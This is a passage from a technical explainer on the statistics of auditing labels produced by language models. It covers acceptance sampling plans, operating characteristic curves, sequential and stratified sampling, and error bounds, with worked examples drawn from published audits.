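Separating 1% from 5% takes 132 items, again with at most three errors. Dodge and Romig got a similar plan for the same two rates in batches of 1,000 pieces, checking 130 pieces and allowing at most three defects, but they fixed only the consumer's risk, at 10%, and then chose the plan that required the least total inspection. The sample grows quickly as the two rates get closer, and separating 2% from 5% takes roughly 300 items.

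Under a plan that allows at most three errors in 65 items, a set of labels passes exactly when the one-sided 90% upper confidence bound on its error rate is no higher than 10%. For 95% confidence, the team has to lower the consumer's risk to 5%, and the smallest plan becomes 89 items with at most four errors.

### The operating characteristic curve

The two conditions cover only two error rates, and the true rate may be neither of them. A plan's *operating characteristic curve* gives the chance of passing at every error rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* computes it by adding up the binomial probabilities of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $c$ errors. Here are some points on the curves of three plans:

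| True error rate | No errors in 59 | At most 3 in 65 | At most 3 in 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 96% | 73% |
| 3% | 17% | 87% | 44% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 59% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 0.1% |

The first two plans need almost the same number of checks, but a set with 5% errors has a 59% chance of passing one and less than a 5% chance of passing the other.

The zero-error rule is popular because 59 clean items are just enough to rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence. But it also rejects a set with only 1% errors 45% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a set would need an error rate below 0.09%, or about one wrong label in 1,150. A team that adopts the rule should expect to discard many good sets, or to be strongly tempted to bend the rule after one unlucky error. Checking 132 items and allowing up to three errors cuts the rejection rate for a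 1% set to about 4%, though it also doubles the chance that a 5% set passes.

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, calculated this trade-off for batches of 1,000 pieces from a process that normally makes 0.45% defective pieces, treating a defect rate of 3% as bad. When a batch failed, inspectors had to examine all of it. A plan that allowed no defects needed a sample of only 75, but 28.7% of normal batches failed, so inspectors examined 340 pieces per batch on average. A plan that allowed two defects needed a sample of 170, but only 4.2% of normal batches failed, so the average fell to 205.

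### Stopping early

Checking every label in a single sampling plan wastes effort when the result is settled early. If the first four labels out of 65 are all wrong, the set fails regardless of the other 61. Stopping at that point is called curtailment.

Double sampling splits the check into two stages. In one of Klie and colleagues' plans, for batches of 1,000 with a good rate of 2% and a bad rate of 5%, the team first checks 144 items. The batch passes if at most three are wrong and fails if more than nine are wrong. If four to nine are wrong, the team checks another 144, and the batch passes if the two samples contain at most nine errors in total. A batch with 2% errors passes at the first stage about two thirds of the time, so checking it takes around 190 items on average.

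Sequential sampling reconsiders the decision after every item. It uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which divides the probability of the results so far under the bad error rate by their probability under the good one. For rates of 2% and 10%, each wrong label multiplies this ratio by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each right label multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. With the standard risks, the set fails once the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha = 18$ and passes once it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, about 0.105. A set with no errors passes after 27 items. One error delays the pass to item 47, and two errors among the first five items fail the set. If the true rate lies between 2% and 10%, the ratio can take many items to reach either limit. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the sample size of the single plan and using its acceptance number.

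These plans allow repeated looks because their limits account for them, but the ordinary upper bound does not. Suppose a team wants to claim an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. It checks 59 items and stops if it finds no errors. If it has found one error, it continues to 93 items, and if it has found two, it continues to 124. Each of these results would support the claim if the team had fixed the sample size in advance. But if exactly 5% of the labels are wrong, a team using this procedure will make the claim 4.8% of the time at the first look, 7.5% by the second, and 9.3% by the third. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) addresses this problem for annotations that arrive over time. It uses cheap model judgments on every item to choose which ones people should audit, and its estimate of the average human label remains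 valid when the team monitors the results and stops once they are precise enough.

### How much checking it saves

Klie and colleagues compared these plans with ordinary confidence intervals under a strict and a relaxed setting. In the strict setting, the plans had a good rate of 1%, a bad rate of 3%, a producer's risk of 1% and a stated consumer's risk of 10%, and the confidence interval extended one percentage point either side of the estimate. In the relaxed setting, the plans had a good rate of 2%, a bad rate of 5%, a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%, and the interval extended two points either side.

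They then simulated 1,000 checks of each of two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. CoNLL 2003, in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations, has errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.4%). IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, has 499 errors in 24,799 reviews (2.0%). Neither dataset is about morality, but the arithmetic depends only on the size of the dataset and the number of errors. The table gives the number of items checked, averaged over the simulations where it varies:

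| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double plan | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double, curtailed | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, curtailed | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Interval, assuming the good rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Interval, assuming the bad rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

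CoNLL failed almost every time under both settings, as it should, since its error rate is above both bad rates. Sequential sampling needed fewer than 100 items to reach that verdict. IMDB's error rate is halfway between the strict setting's 1% and 3%. Its verdicts under that setting were mixed, and each took 462 items on average even with curtailment. Under the relaxed setting, IMDB mostly passed.

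Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can cut the number of checks by up to half with the same statistical guarantees. Most of this saving comes from stopping early. Without early stopping, the single plan for IMDB needs 305 items under the relaxed setting, more than the 260 needed for an interval that assumes the good rate. The kind of guarantee also differs, because an interval gives a range for the error rate that readers can compare with their own standards, while a plan only shows whether the labels passed the team's standards.

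The published plans appear to contain two mistakes. First, for batches of 1,000, the paper gives the relaxed single plan as 425 items with at most eight errors, which would reject a batch with the good rate of 2% about half the time instead of at most 5%. Recalculating with the hypergeometric distribution gives 245 items with at most eight errors, so the digits were probably swapped. Second, both single plans fit a consumer's risk half as large as the one stated. The corrected relaxed plan fits a risk of 10%, while the stated 20% would require only 175 items with at most six errors. The strict plan, 428 items with at most eight errors, fits a risk of 5%, while the stated 10% would require only about 360 items with at most seven errors. The single plans therefore protect users better than the paper states.

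### What a pass guarantees

Klie and colleagues also write that if a set passes, its error rate is below the good rate "with a chance of β". This is loose, because the consumer's risk limits how often sets with the bad rate pass. It isn't the probability that a set that has passed is good, or that it is bad.

As with an upper bound, that probability depends on how common bad sets are. Suppose teams submit 90 datasets with 2% errors and 10 with 10% errors, and the plan checks 65 items from each and allows at most three errors. About 86 of the good sets and one of the bad ones pass, so roughly 1% of the sets that pass are bad. If teams instead submit 10 good sets and 90 bad ones, about 9.6 good and 9.0 bad sets pass, so nearly half of the sets that pass are bad, even though the plan and its 10% consumer's risk are the same.

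In 1929, Dodge and Romig wrote that a consumer would prefer a limit on the share of delivered batches that are bad, but they declined to offer one because it would depend on the producer's future performance. They could instead promise a limit on the share of bad batches that got past the inspector, whatever the producer did.

Later statisticians have calculated the other probability by adding a prior distribution for the error rate. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) did this for batches of 1,200 that had only just passed plans from ISO 2859-1, an international standard. With the small samples that the standard recommends for its more lenient quality levels, the probability that such a batch was worse than the specified level was close to 1. This happens because a plan that rarely rejects good sets has to pass some samples with error rates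 above the good rate. Three errors in 65 items is an observed rate of 4.6%, more than double the good rate of 2%, yet the set passes. The true error rate of a set that only just passes is therefore probably above the good rate, even if it is well below the bad one.

Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, considered an organisation that wants to advertise a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of its records are wrong. They rejected acceptance sampling because it addresses a different question, and used a Bayesian calculation instead. The calculation starts by assuming that every possible number of wrong records is equally likely. For a database of 300 records, the organisation can make its claim after checking 50 records and finding no errors. With one error among the records checked, it must check 77 in total, and with two errors, 101. The claim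 depends on the starting assumption, which they defend as neutral.

### Pass rules for model-made labels

Full acceptance plans still appear to be rare in work on model-made labels. The tianpan.co blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) recommends them for the output of AI agents. It suggests a separate quality level for each kind of output, such as 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong decisions about refunds. The standard tables it uses are organised around the good rate, so a team that sets 0.1% has chosen that sets with 0.1% errors should nearly always pass. The team also needs to look up how often the plan passes a set with 1% or 5% errors.

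One of two related approaches decides item by item who should supply the label. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), a model labels the items on which it is most certain and experts label the rest. The method uses a small number of expert labels to put an upper bound on the error rate at each possible cut-off, then uses these bounds to choose the cut-off. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states as a theorem that, if the bound is valid, the finished dataset meets the target error rate with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. A dataset that would fail an acceptance plan can still meet its target this way, but it needs more expert labels.

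The other approach tests the model as an annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each human annotator by checking which of the two better matches the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does significantly better in at least half of these comparisons, after an allowance for being cheaper than a person. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer version, measured how often its test passes good and bad models, which in effect gives two points on an operating characteristic curve. It tried 45 combinations of models and prompts on a set of images with known labels. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Zero passes out of 36 would only show that the test passes fewer than 8% of such combinations, even if the 36 were independent, which they are not. *AltRA-Test* also warns against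 using the test when human agreement is very low, which may exclude many moral dilemmas. A model that passes can still produce a bad dataset on harder material, so the labels still need to be checked.

### Correcting only the errors found

Correcting the wrong labels found in a spot check barely changes the error rate, though teams often do this and then describe the dataset as checked and corrected. Suppose 68 of the 1,360 labels in a dataset are wrong, or 5%. A random sample of 100 will contain five of them on average. Correcting those leaves 63 wrong labels, or 4.6%. To bring the error rate down to 1% this way, the team would have to check 1,088 items, 80% of the dataset. The team also can't use a recheck of the same 100 items as evidence that the dataset is clean, because the other 1,260 are still unchecked.

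Repair works in Dodge and Romig's procedure because a failed batch gets a complete inspection. If inspectors catch and correct every error, failed batches end up perfect, and only the batches that pass still contain errors. The average error rate after inspection is then

$$\Pr(X \le c \mid p)\; p\; \frac{N-n}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the batch. This average first rises with the incoming error rate $p$ and then falls, because very bad batches nearly always fail and get a full repair. NIST works through an example with batches of 10,000, a sample of 52 and at most three errors allowed. The average after inspection is never higher than about 3.7%, which occurs when 6% of the incoming items are wrong. At that rate inspectors have to examine 3,836 items per batch on average.

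The 3.7% is an average over many batches, not the error rate of any one batch. When 6% of the labels are wrong, 62% of batches pass and keep almost all their errors, while 38% fail and have all their errors corrected. A research team with a single dataset will therefore end up with either almost all of its original errors or none. If the set fails and the team corrects only the errors in the sample, the average doesn't apply, because it assumes that every error in a failed batch is corrected.

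### Trying again until a check passes

A language model can produce a new set of labels in minutes, which makes it easy to discard a set that fails and generate another. If the team repeats this until one passes, the plan's guarantee no longer holds. Suppose that a team accepts a set if 50 checked items are clean, and that its model always mislabels 5% of items. Each set has a 7.7% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five sets passes is

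$$1 - (1 - 0.95^{50})^5 = 0.33.$$

A third of such teams will therefore end up with a clean sample of 50, and a paper that describes only the last attempt will look like one from a team that passed the first time. Drawing a new sample from the same dataset after a failure has much the same effect.

The team can allow for extra attempts if it sets their number beforehand. To keep the total chance of passing a set with 5% errors below 5% over five attempts, each attempt should have at most a 1% chance of passing it. This takes 90 clean items per attempt instead of 59. The team still needs the larger sample if it improves its prompt after each failure, because the new labels may well be better but could still have too many errors.

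Reporting the failed attempts helps too. Suppose four sets fail, with a total of ten errors among 200 checked labels, and the fifth has none in 50. If the same model and prompt produced all five sets, the best estimate of their error rate is 10 in 250, or 4%.

### Wheeler's objection

Some quality-control specialists think factories should abandon acceptance sampling. In *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1* (Wheeler, 2014), the statistician Donald Wheeler objects that any judgment about a batch extrapolates from measured pieces to unmeasured ones. In the discussion below the article, he describes a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour and accepted or rejected them all on the basis of six. His comparison with rolling dice is fair, because a rule that requires all six pieces to be free of defects passes a batch with 10% defects 53% of the time.

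That plant's problem was its sample size, though, and the general objection is weaker for datasets than for warehouses. A team with a list of every item can have a computer draw the sample at random. A random sample justifies conclusions about the whole list, even if the errors cluster in parts of it, but not about labels the model hasn't produced yet.

A second objection, from Wheeler (2014) in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 2*, is that users of these plans must believe two contradictory things: "Each lot is uniform, and successive lots are completely different." If a process is stable, every batch has about the same error rate, and chance decides which ones pass. Suppose a model mislabels 5% of items in every set it produces. The plan that checks 65 items and allows up to three errors passes 59% of these sets, and the sets that pass are no better than the ones that fail.

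William Levinson, a reader of the article, replied that sampling standards allow for change through their switching rules. If two out of five batches fail, inspectors suspect a problem with the process and move to a stricter plan. Another reader asked whether it would be better still for suppliers to send a chart of the production run, and Wheeler agreed "absolutely". When Wheeler restated the case in *How Acceptance Sampling Works* (2022), the quality consultant Tom Pyzdek commented that the profession should drop acceptance sampling.

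Levinson's reply works for a team that generates labels in a long series of batches, where the error rate may change with the model, the prompt or the topic. The team can use a sampling plan to catch bad batches, and the record of passes and failures to notice when the process changes. Most moral datasets appear once, so there is no series to monitor, and Wheeler's complaint that textbooks never explain what you know about the batch you have just sampled applies to them. A team can still use the two inequalities to choose its sample size, but readers told only that the labels passed can't tell whether the sample of 65 items had no errors, which gives an upper bound of 4.5% on the error rate, or three, which gives 11.5%.

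## How does sampling by topic or difficulty change the answer?

In stratified sampling, a team divides its dataset into parts called *strata*, such as topics or difficulty levels, and draws a separate random sample from each. This can make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise, and it can provide an upper bound on the error rate within each stratum. The separate bounds matter because a set of labels can have an acceptable overall error rate even if a fifth of the labels on one topic are wrong. But both aims rely on the same limited number of checks, and dividing the checks to suit one aim can harm the other.

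Suppose 80% of the items in a large dataset are easy and 20% are hard, and the model mislabels 2% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. The team can tell easy items from hard ones but doesn't know either error rate, and it can make at most 100 checks.

### A better estimate for the whole dataset

Let $W_h$ be the share of the dataset in stratum $h$, $p_h$ the error rate there, $n_h$ the number of items the team checks, and $\hat p_h$ the share of those items with wrong labels. The stratified estimate weights each result by the size of its stratum:

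$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

The variance formula is for large strata, and it slightly overstates the variance when the team checks a large fraction of a small stratum. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* why the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over all the samples the team could have drawn. The average of a random sample from each stratum is unbiased for that stratum, so the weighted sum is unbiased for the whole dataset, even if some strata get far more than their share of the checks.

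The simplest division is *proportional allocation*, in which each stratum's share of the checks equals its share of the dataset. In the example, the team checks 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. The standard error is then 2.18 percentage points, compared with 2.30 for a simple random sample of 100. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. A simple random sample would need about 111 items to reach the same standard error as the stratified sample.

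To see why the gain is so small, split the variance of a single randomly drawn item into variation within strata and variation between them:

$$p(1-p) = \sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h) \;+\; \sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2.$$

Proportional allocation fixes the number of hard items in the sample, which removes the variation between strata. The variation within strata remains, because the team still picks the hard items at random. In the example, the variation between strata is only 10% of the total, even though one stratum's error rate is ten times the other's.

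*Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an audit in which a human reviewer who could not see the automated labels checked 1,000 of 19,405 publications, in a sample that matched the mix of sources in the full collection. The paper approximates the margin of error with the formula for a simple random sample. This is cautious, because sampling each source in proportion to its size normally makes an estimate more precise. For an observed rate of 50%, the margin is 3.0 percentage points. The paper then multiplies one set of automated counts by 0.415 to correct for the errors the audit found. A single multiplier can correct a total, but it could be far off for a group whose labels are more or less accurate than average.

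*Neyman allocation* assigns checks to each stratum in proportion to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, so strata that are large or hard to predict get more. The value is 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 for the easy items and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.080 for the hard ones, so the team checks 58 easy items and 42 hard ones. The standard error falls to 1.92 points. A simple random sample would need about 143 items to match that.

With this division, the team can't report the raw percentage of errors in the sample. The error rate among the 100 checked items will average 9.6%, well above the true rate of 5.6%, because the sample has about twice as many hard items as a proportional sample would. The weights correct for this. In a dataset of 10,000 items, each checked easy item stands for 138 items and each checked hard item for 48.

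Neyman allocation requires the error rates the team is trying to measure, but rough guesses often suffice. A team that guesses 5% for the easy items and 10% for the hard ones will check 74 and 26, for a standard error of 2.04 points. But if the easy and hard items turn out to have the same error rate, 5.6%, checking 58 and 42 gives a standard error of 2.52 points, which is worse than the 2.30 from a simple random sample.

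Guesses from a small pilot check are also unreliable. If 2% of the easy labels are wrong, a pilot of 20 easy items will contain no errors 67% of the time. When that happens, the formula assigns all the remaining checks to the hard items, as if every easy label were correct.

Liu and colleagues tested using a pilot sample to allocate human checks. They used existing sets of human judgments and revealed only the labels each method selected. For 17 of 19 question-answering systems, moving the allocation only partway towards the pilot-based one gave a lower mean squared error than allocating by automatic scores alone. On datasets of human preferences, the same approach helped in only one of eight configurations. For the 19 systems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. One likely reason is that the pilot results both guide the later checks and count in the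 final estimate.

### The bound from a clean sample

Stratification makes the estimate more precise, but proportional allocation leaves the upper bound from a clean sample exactly where it was. With $nW_h$ checks in stratum $h$, the chance that all $n$ labels are right is $\prod_h (1-p_h)^{nW_h}$. Take the logarithm and divide by $n$. Because the logarithm is a concave function, an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

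$$\sum_h W_h \ln(1-p_h) \;\le\; \ln\Big(1-\sum_h W_h\,p_h\Big) = \ln(1-p).$$

At a given overall error rate, a proportional sample is therefore no more likely to be clean than a simple random sample of the same size. In the example, the chances are 0.23% for the proportional sample and 0.31% for the simple random sample. The chances are equal when every stratum has the same error rate. The team can't rule that out in advance, so the worst case is the same as for a simple random sample, and 100 clean items still give a bound of 3.0%.

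The exact bounds also remain valid for proportional samples that contain errors. In 1956 Wassily Hoeffding proved that a low error count is most likely when every item has the same chance of being wrong, provided the expected count is at least one above the observed count. This condition holds at the 95% bounds for the samples considered here.

Oversampling the hard items raises the bound on the overall error rate but lowers the bound for the hard items. Suppose the team checks 58 easy items and 42 hard ones and finds no errors. The overall bound is the highest error rate at which such a sample would still contain no errors 5% of the time. In the worst case, all the errors are among the easy items, which the team sampled less relative to their share of the dataset. Up to 5.0% of the easy labels could then be wrong, and because easy items make up 80% of the dataset, that is 4.0% of all labels.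 The bound for the hard items falls from 13.9% to 6.9%.

| Easy and hard items checked | Standard error at 2% and 20% errors | Bound for the whole if clean | Bound for easy items if clean | Bound for hard items if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 (proportional) | 2.18 points | 3.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| 58 and 42 (Neyman) | 1.92 points | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 50 and 50 (equal) | 1.95 points | 4.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

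The standard errors matter most to a team whose labels are as bad as those in the example. Its samples will almost never be free of errors, so it mainly needs a precise estimate, and Neyman allocation is best for that. The bounds matter most to a team that expects hardly any errors and wants to state one low bound for the whole dataset. That team is better off checking each group in proportion to its size.

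Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) find the same conflict in a different way in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They derive a bound on the estimation error that holds for any error rates in the strata. Proportional allocation makes this bound tightest, while Neyman allocation minimises the variance.

If the allocation is not proportional and the checkers find errors, no single binomial formula gives the bound. Researchers then usually put the stratified variance into an approximate interval, which can contain the true error rate less often than its stated confidence level. Marchesin and Silvello tested this approach in simulated audits of factual databases. They used two strata, based on how many links each subject has, and drew facts in groups about the same subject. On a database of sports facts, stratifying reduced the average number of checks from 128 to 100, but the adjusted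 Wilson interval then contained the true accuracy 92% of the time instead of 98%. In their artificial database, errors were scattered at random, so error rates did not differ systematically between strata. Stratifying left the number of checks at about 122, and the interval contained the true accuracy 88% of the time instead of 93%.

### A bound for each topic

Suppose a team spreads 200 checks evenly over ten equally large topics and finds no errors. The bound for the whole dataset is 1.5%. But each topic has only 20 checked items, so the bound for a single topic is 13.9%, the same as for the hard items under proportional allocation.

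Each of these ten bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the ten samples are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A team that wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by ten and allows each bound only a 0.5% chance of being too low. The bound for each topic then rises to $1-0.005^{1/20}$, or about 23%.

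| Clean items per topic | Total for ten topics | Bound for the whole | Bound for one topic | Bound for each topic, all ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.0% | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| 20 | 200 | 1.5% | 13.9% | 23.3% |
| 50 | 500 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 104 | 1,040 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 5.0% |

To rule out a 5% error rate in every topic at once, the team must check more than 1,000 items and find no errors, compared with 59 for the dataset as a whole. A reader who cares about one topic, and chose it before seeing the results, can use the uncorrected bound. The correction is necessary for a claim about all the topics, or about a topic chosen because its result looks good.

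Small samples per topic can also make error rates look different when they are the same. If exactly 5% of the labels in every topic are wrong, three or four of the ten samples of 20 will typically contain no errors. There is a 54% chance that at least one sample will contain three or more, an observed error rate of at least 15%. A team could easily conclude that its model is reliable on family duties and poor on workplace honesty when the two error rates are identical.

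A random sample gives looser bounds for rare labels. If 5% of the items carry the label "loyalty", a random sample of 200 will include about ten of them, and if all ten are correct, the upper bound on that label's error rate is 26%. Among the Russian value texts on which the two models agreed, Security was almost ten times as common as Benevolence. A proportional sample of 200 would contain about 57 Security texts and six Benevolence texts. If all of them were right, the bounds would be 5.1% for Security and 39% for Benevolence. A team that wants a useful bound for Benevolence has to oversample it and then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

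Checking items labeled "loyalty" shows how many of those labels are wrong, but not how many loyalty scenarios the model has put under other labels. To find those, the checkers have to look at the rest of the dataset and choose a label for each item themselves, instead of approving or rejecting the model's label.

### Strata built from model confidence

To sample by difficulty, the team must sort every item before anyone checks it. Disagreement among human checkers is a good sign of difficulty, but it is available only for items that people have already judged. Teams can instead form strata using a language model's stated confidence in each label, or its disagreement with a second model that labels the same items.

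On items that two models label differently, their error rates average at least 50%. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error, because two models can make the same mistake. The team therefore still has to check some of the items on which the models agree. If it checks none, those labels could have any error rate, and weighting the results from other items can't correct for the missing checks.

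A model's stated confidence can help sort items into strata even when it is inaccurate. Choi and colleagues found that models were often far too sure of their answers. On one set of exam questions with images, a model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost 60 points. Such overconfidence doesn't bias the stratified estimate, which relies only on random draws within each stratum and the known sizes of the strata.

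They tested this on multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% correctly. They sorted the answers into strata by confidence, simulated thousands of audits with 200 checked answers each, and measured the typical error of the estimated accuracy. The typical error was 2.46 points with proportional allocation, 2.41 points with a Neyman allocation based on the true rates, and 4.56 points with the same number of checks in every stratum.

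A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional allocation helps. Equal allocation is much worse than not stratifying, and is roughly as precise as a random sample of 75 items. This is because most answers had similar confidence, so a few strata contained most of the dataset but received only a small part of the checks. In the example with 80% easy items, equal allocation did almost as well as Neyman allocation, but only because there were two strata and the smaller one had far more errors. With many strata of very different sizes, checking equal numbers from each is a poor default for estimating the overall rate.

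*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* also supports a simple procedure. Liu and colleagues sorted items into ten strata by an automatic score, sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human judgments. Also using the scores to correct the estimate lowered the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3% in their main comparisons. Disproportionate sampling brought larger gains on some datasets but made the estimate worse on others, where the automatic scores indicated high confidence but the human judgments varied widely. This seems a real risk for moral labels, since a model can assign high confidence to its verdict on a dilemma that divides people. A team that checks few high-confidence items would then under-sample some of its most doubtful labels.

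Having people check a larger share of some groups than others saves more when the model's reliability differs more between groups. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where the model's ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in the first group and 30% in the second. The cheapest plan with the same statistical power as 200 human reviews has people check a smaller share of the first group.

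A team that oversamples difficult items needs to record each item's chance of selection to estimate the overall error rate. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked several models for advice on dilemmas from a Reddit forum, and GPT-4.1-mini classified each free-form answer by whom it blamed. Two people checked a sample of 100 answers that deliberately included extra ambiguous ones, and 59 remained after duplicates were removed. The machine label matched one checker's verdict in 47.5% of cases and the other's in 55.9%. The error rate across all the answers could be much lower than in this sample, but calculating it would require knowing how strongly the sample favoured ambiguous answers.

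### Do errors gather in the hard items?

In image recognition, harder items are clearly more likely to have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection whose labels people have since checked twice. By the newer check, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. A single classifier gets about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison fail on 1,892 images, and 61% of the ones annotators could decide have a wrong label.

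A mislabeled image counts as an error for every classifier that recognises it correctly, so a filter that keeps only the images that models fail on collects mislabeled images along with hard ones.

Another of Guo's tests is closer to moral judgment because it concerns disagreement between people. Ten people had answered each question in a collection about pictures, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% of the official answers were disputed, compared with 66% among the questions that all six vision-language models failed.

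Builders of moral benchmarks sometimes want to keep only the items that current models get wrong, so that the test stays difficult. An upper bound on the original pool's error rate doesn't apply to the filtered set, so the team has to check that set separately. Careful human review after filtering may keep the error rate from rising. ImageNet-A, a set of images that a classifier got wrong, also went through human selection. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 sampled images they could decide, about the same as in ImageNet itself.

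Stratifying by model failures still improves precision only modestly. The images on which all 66 classifiers fail make up about 4% of the collection and contain roughly a fifth of its wrong labels. The other wrong labels are spread over the remaining images, where about 9% of the labels are wrong. If a team divided the collection by whether a single classifier gets each image right, then by Guo's figures proportional allocation would reduce the number of checks needed for a given precision by about 10%, and Neyman allocation by about 19%.

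The gain may be larger for moral labels. Zhang and colleagues had a model rate 229 act descriptions, and 18 of the 22 mismatches were on the 38 acts where the human annotators disagreed. If a team could identify those 38 acts in advance, proportional allocation would save about a third of the checks and Neyman allocation about half. These savings are upper limits, because model confidence or disagreement between models predicts human disagreement only imperfectly. The estimates also come from a small set of short descriptions.

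### What three divided checks can rule out

Besides the check of ambiguous answers, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran one that drew almost equal samples from strata of almost equal size. They collected reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before answering, from three models judging moral dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 9,819 traces for whether the model settled on a verdict early and whether it went back to test its reasoning. People then checked 99 traces, 33 from each model and 33 from each of three prompt formats. Gemini's labels matched the human labels in 87% of cases for early commitment and 89% for testing, or 13 and 11 mismatches.

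Each model supplied about a third of all the traces, so the sample is close to proportional and the ordinary exact bounds apply. They are 20.1% for early commitment and 17.7% for testing. The bounds for a single model are much weaker. With 33 traces from one model, the upper bound would be 8.7% even if there were no mismatches, and it is 25.6% with four mismatches, which is about the average here.

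The separate bounds matter because the paper compares the models. According to the machine labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed early in 51.2% of its traces, DeepSeek R1 in 55.1% and QwQ-32B in 68.4%. Labeling errors could easily explain the four-point gap between Claude and DeepSeek. They are less likely to explain the 17-point gap between Claude and QwQ, because many errors would have to go in opposite directions for the two models.

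The second check is larger but more uneven. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, had GPT-4o label Reddit posts with the Schwartz value most at stake and with the verdict that someone strongly committed to that value would give. Two people rated the labels on 290 posts, about 10% of the posts for each of the ten values. If none of the 290 labels were wrong, the overall bound would be 1.0%. The values differ greatly in size, however, and so do the bounds for each:

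| Value | Posts in the main analysis | Posts checked at 10% | Bound if all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction, Security, Conformity, Benevolence, Universalism | 500 each | about 50 each | 5.8% |
| Power | 243 | about 24 | 11.7% |
| Achievement | 95 | about 10 | 25.9% |

These seven values account for about 284 of the checked posts, which leaves about six for Stimulation, Hedonism and Tradition together, an average of about two each. If a value had two checked posts and both labels were right, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 78%. Nie and colleagues sensibly leave those three values out of their main results.

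The actual bounds are unknown because the two people rated the labels from 1 to 5 instead of calling them right or wrong. The average for the choice of value was 4.10, where 2 means "mostly unreasonable" and 5 means "clearly reasonable". That could mean that no rating was below 4, or that 30% were 2 and the rest were 5. A count of the low ratings for each value would be especially useful for Conformity, where Nie and colleagues report that their training method failed. The ratings of the 50 or so Conformity posts could help show whether poor labels contributed to the failure.

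The third check comes from *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of whether models know the limits of their own abilities. Although the benchmark isn't about morality, the check shows how much a single overall percentage can hide. Wang audited 420 items from six experiments without seeing the automated labels, and agreed with 89.8% of those labels.

| Experiment | Items checked | Disagreements | Upper bound on the disagreement rate |
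|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 24.7% |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 6b | 220 (all) | 35 | 15.9%, an exact count |
| 9 | 50 | 1 | 9.1% |

More than half of the audited items come from Experiment 6b, so the 89.8% mostly describes that experiment. Wang stresses that agreement was between 98% and 100% in Experiments 3, 4, 5 and 9, which matter most for the main findings. Those figures describe only the samples, and perfect agreement on 25 items is still compatible with a disagreement rate as high as 11.3%. If the bounds for all four experiments must hold at once, the figure for each group of 25 rises to 16.1%.

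Wang attributes nearly all the disagreements to software that misread the models' answers, counts only one as a labeling error, and reports an error rate of 0.24%, or one in 420. But that error was in Experiment 1, where Wang checked only 50 items, so the rate for that experiment is one in 50, or 2%, with an upper bound of 9.1%.

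## What if the checked items are not independent or not drawn at random?

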